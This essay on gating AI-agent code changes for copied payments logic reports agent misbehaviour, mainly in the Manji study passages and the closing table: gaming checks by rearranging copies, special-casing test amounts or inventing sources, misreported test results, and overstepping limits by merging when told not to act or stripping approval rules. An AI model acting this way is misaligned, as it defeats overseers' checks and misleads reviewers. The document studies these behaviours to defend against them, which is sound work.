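Steps 1 to 4 compare only paths and hashes, so they finish quickly and their results need little interpretation. The agent can fix most of the problems they find, and add any missing declaration, before a reviewer opens the change. The gate should also collect its findings in one message. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a gate with up to seven specialised AI reviewers and a coordinating agent that removes duplicate findings, judges their severity and posts a single comment.

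A new declaration changes the proposed code, so the gate has to start again from step 1. Otherwise it may rely on an old result for code that nobody checked. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied 786 merged pull requests at a financial software startup where agents did most of the work. One merge script read a summary status instead of the required test. It recorded four merges as passing, although the test had failed for three of them and hadn't started for the fourth. A merge tool should read the result of each named check on the exact version it will merge.

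### Why a hash match can block and a middling score can't

If a new file has the same hash as payments/limits.py, the two files are almost certainly identical. The fix is also obvious, since the agent can delete the copy and import the original. The team only has to exclude trivial files. Many Python folders contain an empty \_\_init\_\_.py, for example, and all empty files have the same hash.

A file that is 55% similar to a module could be an edited copy, a test that repeats the module's logic, or another module built from the same template. In the chardet comparison, a three-line start file scored highest, while a file with substantive overlaps scored about 10%. Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the home page of MOSS, describes relying solely on the scores as a misuse and leaves the decision to a person who has read the matching code.

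Blocking changes above a fixed similarity score can also lead the agent to lower the score without removing the copied code. If the gate reports "62%, limit 60%", the agent can rename and rearrange code until the score is 59%. The copy still does the same job, but the reviewer has less evidence of where it came from.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, and 10 of them contain a copy or rewrite that the team would want to stop. The calculation below uses the rates at which UniXcoder and the syntax comparison flagged derived and other pairs in *Launder-Bench*. It is only an illustration, because these rates come from whole repositories, not single changes, and *Launder-Bench* doesn't offer its reference band as a threshold for practical use.

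```text
                       UniXcoder               Syntax comparison
Real alarms            10 × 2.3%  = 0.23       10 × 12.4%  =   1.24
False alarms           990 × 0.4% = 3.96       990 × 12.8% = 126.72
All alarms                          4.19                     127.96
Share that are real                 5.5%                       1.0%
```

UniXcoder would raise about four alarms, each with roughly a one in 18 chance of being real. At that rate, it would find one real case for about every 4,300 changes the team merged and miss more than 40 others. The syntax comparison would send reviewers 128 changes to find one real case, which is no better than picking changes at random.

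Even with UniXcoder's false-positive rate of 0.4%, a large share of alarms can be false, because there are 99 harmless changes for every real case. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed the same effect in detecting computer break-ins. Its example assumes two break-ins a day among 100,000 events. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every break-in can raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 events. Axelsson also cites research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

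In the payments example, at least half of the alarms will be real if the false-positive rate is no more than about a hundredth of the detection rate. A tool that finds 80% of the copies can therefore flag at most 0.8% of harmless changes. Comparing text against a few protected files might achieve this. If it found 8 of the 10 cases and flagged 0.5% of the harmless changes, it would raise 8 real alarms and 5 false ones. Both rates are assumptions, and a team should replace them with rates from its own history.

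### Requiring access as well as resemblance

How much the combined test of access and resemblance improves these numbers depends on three assumptions:

- **Real cases:** the log shows that the agent had read the original in 90% of them. In the others, the model recalled the code or obtained it by a route outside the log.
- **Harmless changes, optimistic:** the log shows such a read for 4.7% of them, whether or not the code resembles the original. This is the share of harmless runs that Tether blocked across both benchmarks, as Sistla and colleagues report. It covers a whole security policy, so it is only a stand-in.
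- **Harmless changes, pessimistic:** the log shows such a read for half of the harmless changes that resemble the original, because agents often use existing code as a model for legitimate work.

| Test | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder alone | 0.23 | 3.96 | 5.5% |
| UniXcoder with access, optimistic | 0.21 | 0.19 | 53% |
| UniXcoder with access, pessimistic | 0.21 | 1.98 | 9% |
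| Syntax comparison alone | 1.24 | 126.72 | 1.0% |
| Syntax comparison with access, optimistic | 1.12 | 5.96 | 16% |
| Syntax comparison with access, pessimistic | 1.12 | 63.36 | 1.7% |

Requiring that the agent has also read the original can remove most of the false alarms, but only if agents rarely read the original before writing harmless code that resembles it. A team can estimate how often this happens by checking the logs behind the harmless lookalikes it found when setting its threshold. The combined test misses every real case that the similarity tool misses, plus some that the tool finds. With a detector as weak as UniXcoder, nearly all real cases still go undetected.

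### VibeGuard, a tested gate

In April, Xie (2026) presented *VibeGuard*, a gate that inspects a package just before publication. Xie built it after Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code in a package's source map, a file that helps with debugging. Its five scanners look for exposed source code, faulty packaging settings, passwords and keys, risky dependencies, and stray private files.

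Its default policy allows no critical or high-severity findings and at most five of medium severity. Some rules, including one against source maps that contain the original code, block a package regardless of these counts. A gate for copied code can similarly block every hash match and leave similarity scores to a person's judgement.

Xie tested VibeGuard on eight synthetic projects, seven with planted faults and one without. The tool reported all 17 faults and raised two false alarms, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 89%. It made the right decision on every project under each of three policies.

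Such a small test is weak evidence about ordinary use. Seven of the eight projects were faulty, compared with 10 of the 1,000 changes in the alarm calculation, and precision falls when faults are rare. The single clean project provides almost no evidence about wrongful blocks, because a gate that blocked half of all clean projects would still have a 50% chance of letting this one through. Xie treats the recall as an upper bound until someone tests the tool on real projects.

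VibeGuard wouldn't detect Change A, because its dependency scanner reads package.json and requirements.txt and doesn't search for copied code.

### Changes A, B and C at the finished gate

| Change | Checks it passes | Check that catches it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pasted date code | Manifest, path and hash rules | Search for third-party code | The agent adds an entry to VENDORED.md, and the allow-list's maintainers review it |
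| B, copied limit | Manifest, path and hash rules | Test with 10,001, caller check and similarity check | The failed test blocks the change, and the payments team receives a comparison of the two files |
| C, new limit function | Manifest, path and hash rules, and probably the similarity check | Caller check, and the test if the new ceiling is higher | The payments team decides whether the new function is acceptable |

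Change B passes the hash check in step 3 because the agent changed one number in the copy. The test in step 6 fails because the service now accepts a transfer of 10,001. If the agent had copied the module without changing the limit, the hash check would have caught the copy.

The test catches Change C only if it covers a type of customer with a ceiling above 10,000. Otherwise, the gate depends on the caller check, whose error rates nobody has measured.

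A rewrite of the date library would still pass the combined checks, because no text matches and no protected function loses a caller. The search also still misses very short copies and copies from sources outside its index, and the caller check still misses a new way to send money that has its own limit.

### Moving the decision out of reach of copied code

All the checks on source text try to find a second copy of the transfer limit. The team can instead make a second copy harmless by moving the limit into a separate payment service and giving the bank key only to that service.

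```text
Before
  transfer handler:  calls check_limit, then sends the money with the bank key

After
  transfer handler:  sends a transfer request to the payment service
  payment service:   calls check_limit, then sends the money with the bank key
```

An agent can still copy check_limit to transfers/ or write transfer_allowed. The handler can use either function to reject a transfer early, but not to approve one. The copied code has no bank key, so a transfer of 25,000 fails at the payment service whatever the handler's function returns.

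The service has to send the money itself. If it only returned "yes" or "no" while the handler kept the key, an agent could remove the call to the service, just as Change B redirected the call to check_limit.

The team can also use a signed approval, in which the payment service signs the amount, the recipient, an expiry time and a single-use number. The program that sends the money verifies the signature. If the signature left out the amount, an approval for 100 could be used to transfer 25,000. A third option is to set database permissions so that the handler's account can run one stored procedure, which enforces the limit, but cannot write directly to the transfers table.

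Manji recommends enforcing an agent's limits in the tool or service that performs the action, after finding that written instructions weren't enough. One agent told to research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of 45 standing corrections the company had written for its agents, 35 existed only as text. This evidence is about permission to merge code, not to move money, but the weakness is the same. The agents could also change the branch protection because they used an administrator's account. Similarly, the payment service protects the limit only if agents can't read its key or deploy a new version without approval.

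#### Testing the outcome

The team can connect the service to a fake bank and request transfers of 10,000 and 10,001 for each type of customer. The test should count the transfers that reach the fake bank, because the handler's reply may not match what happened.

In production, a daily query can list every completed transfer above the limit, whichever route it took through the program, including routes nobody thought to test. However, it finds a violation only after the money has been sent.

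#### Cost

A separate service adds a network call to every transfer and gives the team another program to deploy and monitor. Developers also need a stand-in for it on their own machines. Transfers stop whenever the service is down, which is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month if it is unavailable 0.1% of the time. This is a lot of overhead for a sixty-line module, but it can be worthwhile for a decision that moves money, reveals personal data or deletes records.

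#### Where it can't work

The method works only when the harmful step needs something the team can withhold. This rules out several cases:

- **Ordinary library code.** The date functions in Change A need no key or permission, so the team has nothing to withhold. The same is true of most third-party libraries.
- **Programs on a customer's own device.** If the program has to work offline, the customer holds both the check and everything it protects.
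- **Results that people act on directly.** A service can calculate the correct interest rate, but other code can still display a different one.
- **Harms in the text itself.** A licence duty or a leaked trade secret remains whether or not the copied code ever runs.

### Upkeep

A team can first run the gate without letting it block merges. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a set of Anthropic's agents that review pull requests and approve those a team's policy allows. Anthropic advises most customers to run the approval agent in observe-only mode first. Running a copy check this way shows the team how many alarms the gate would raise and how many are real.

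#### Reviewer fatigue

People who review many agent-written changes may start to look less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people, using 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests from 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved.

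Developers report strain from AI-generated code. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% agreed that AI-written code had affected their fatigue. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9% of reviewers called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a major problem.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. A team can also request human review less often. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a summary of an Anthropic blog post, the Claude Code team uses a classifier to sort changes by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one, and high-risk changes need two. The team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it had to revert fell by over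 40%. A classifier could easily rate Change B as low-risk, because the diff shows a plausible new file and one edited import. Any finding from the caller check should therefore go to the payments team, whatever the risk rating.

Reviewers also need something more useful than the diff. Both engineers in Manji's study said that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. For Change B, the gate can show reviewers the original module beside the copy, along with the result of the 10,001 transfer. The team can also occasionally insert a known copy to check whether reviewers still notice it.

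#### Exceptions

Some copying is deliberate, so people will be tempted to switch off a merge check that allows no exceptions. In Manji's study, a script removed the approval requirement, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Eighteen of that week's 59 merges lacked a valid approval when merged.

An exception should cover one file or one change and leave the rule in force for everything else. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) describes path exceptions that let a team, for example, block compiled Java archives everywhere except in the one folder that needs them. GitHub's *Push rule delegated bypass and custom property regex support are generally available* (2025) describes a process in which a developer requests an exception and someone else reviews it, with a record of the decision. For a permitted copy, the record should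 contain the reason, the hashes of both files, an owner and an expiry date.

#### False accusations of copying

An alarm about copied code can sound like an accusation of theft, especially if the change came from an outside contributor. With UniXcoder's rates in the alarm calculation, about 17 of every 18 alarms would be false.

The gate's message should describe the match and ask about its source: "Lines 41 to 240 match example-dates 2.4.1. Please add an entry to VENDORED.md or explain the match." A reviewer who suspects copying should read both pieces of code, and check the log if there is one, before raising the matter with anyone outside the team. Stanford's advice on MOSS is that a case should stand on its own, whether a tool or a person noticed it first. If the suspicion proves wrong, the team should record that so the same match doesn't raise suspicion again.

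#### Agents that satisfy the check without fixing the problem

An agent working to get a change merged may find a way to pass a check without fixing the underlying problem. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because a failed check looks to the agent like any other failed test.

| Check | How a change can pass without a real fix | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | The agent rearranges the copy until the score is low enough | Tell the agent to call the original, and show the score only to reviewers |
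| Caller check | The handler calls check_limit and ignores the result | Test the outcome of a transfer |
| Declaration | The agent invents a source or version | Compare the code with the declared release |
| Test with 10,001 | The code treats that amount as a special case | Vary the amounts, and keep some tests where agents can't read them |
| Human approval | An agent submits the approval through a person's account | Keep the credentials for approval away from agents |

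Agents can submit approvals without breaking any rule, and at Manji's company this was the intended workflow. After the team tightened its gate, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those by an automatic dependency updater, had a valid approval from someone other than the author. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent session using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these as the lead's approvals, and nobody can now tell which decisions the lead made.

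Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts, listing only people in the code owners file, and requiring approval from a code owner. Agents can still comment on a change, but their approvals don't count. For the payments service, only people should be able to change the gate's thresholds and exceptions, because an agent that can edit them doesn't need to satisfy the check.
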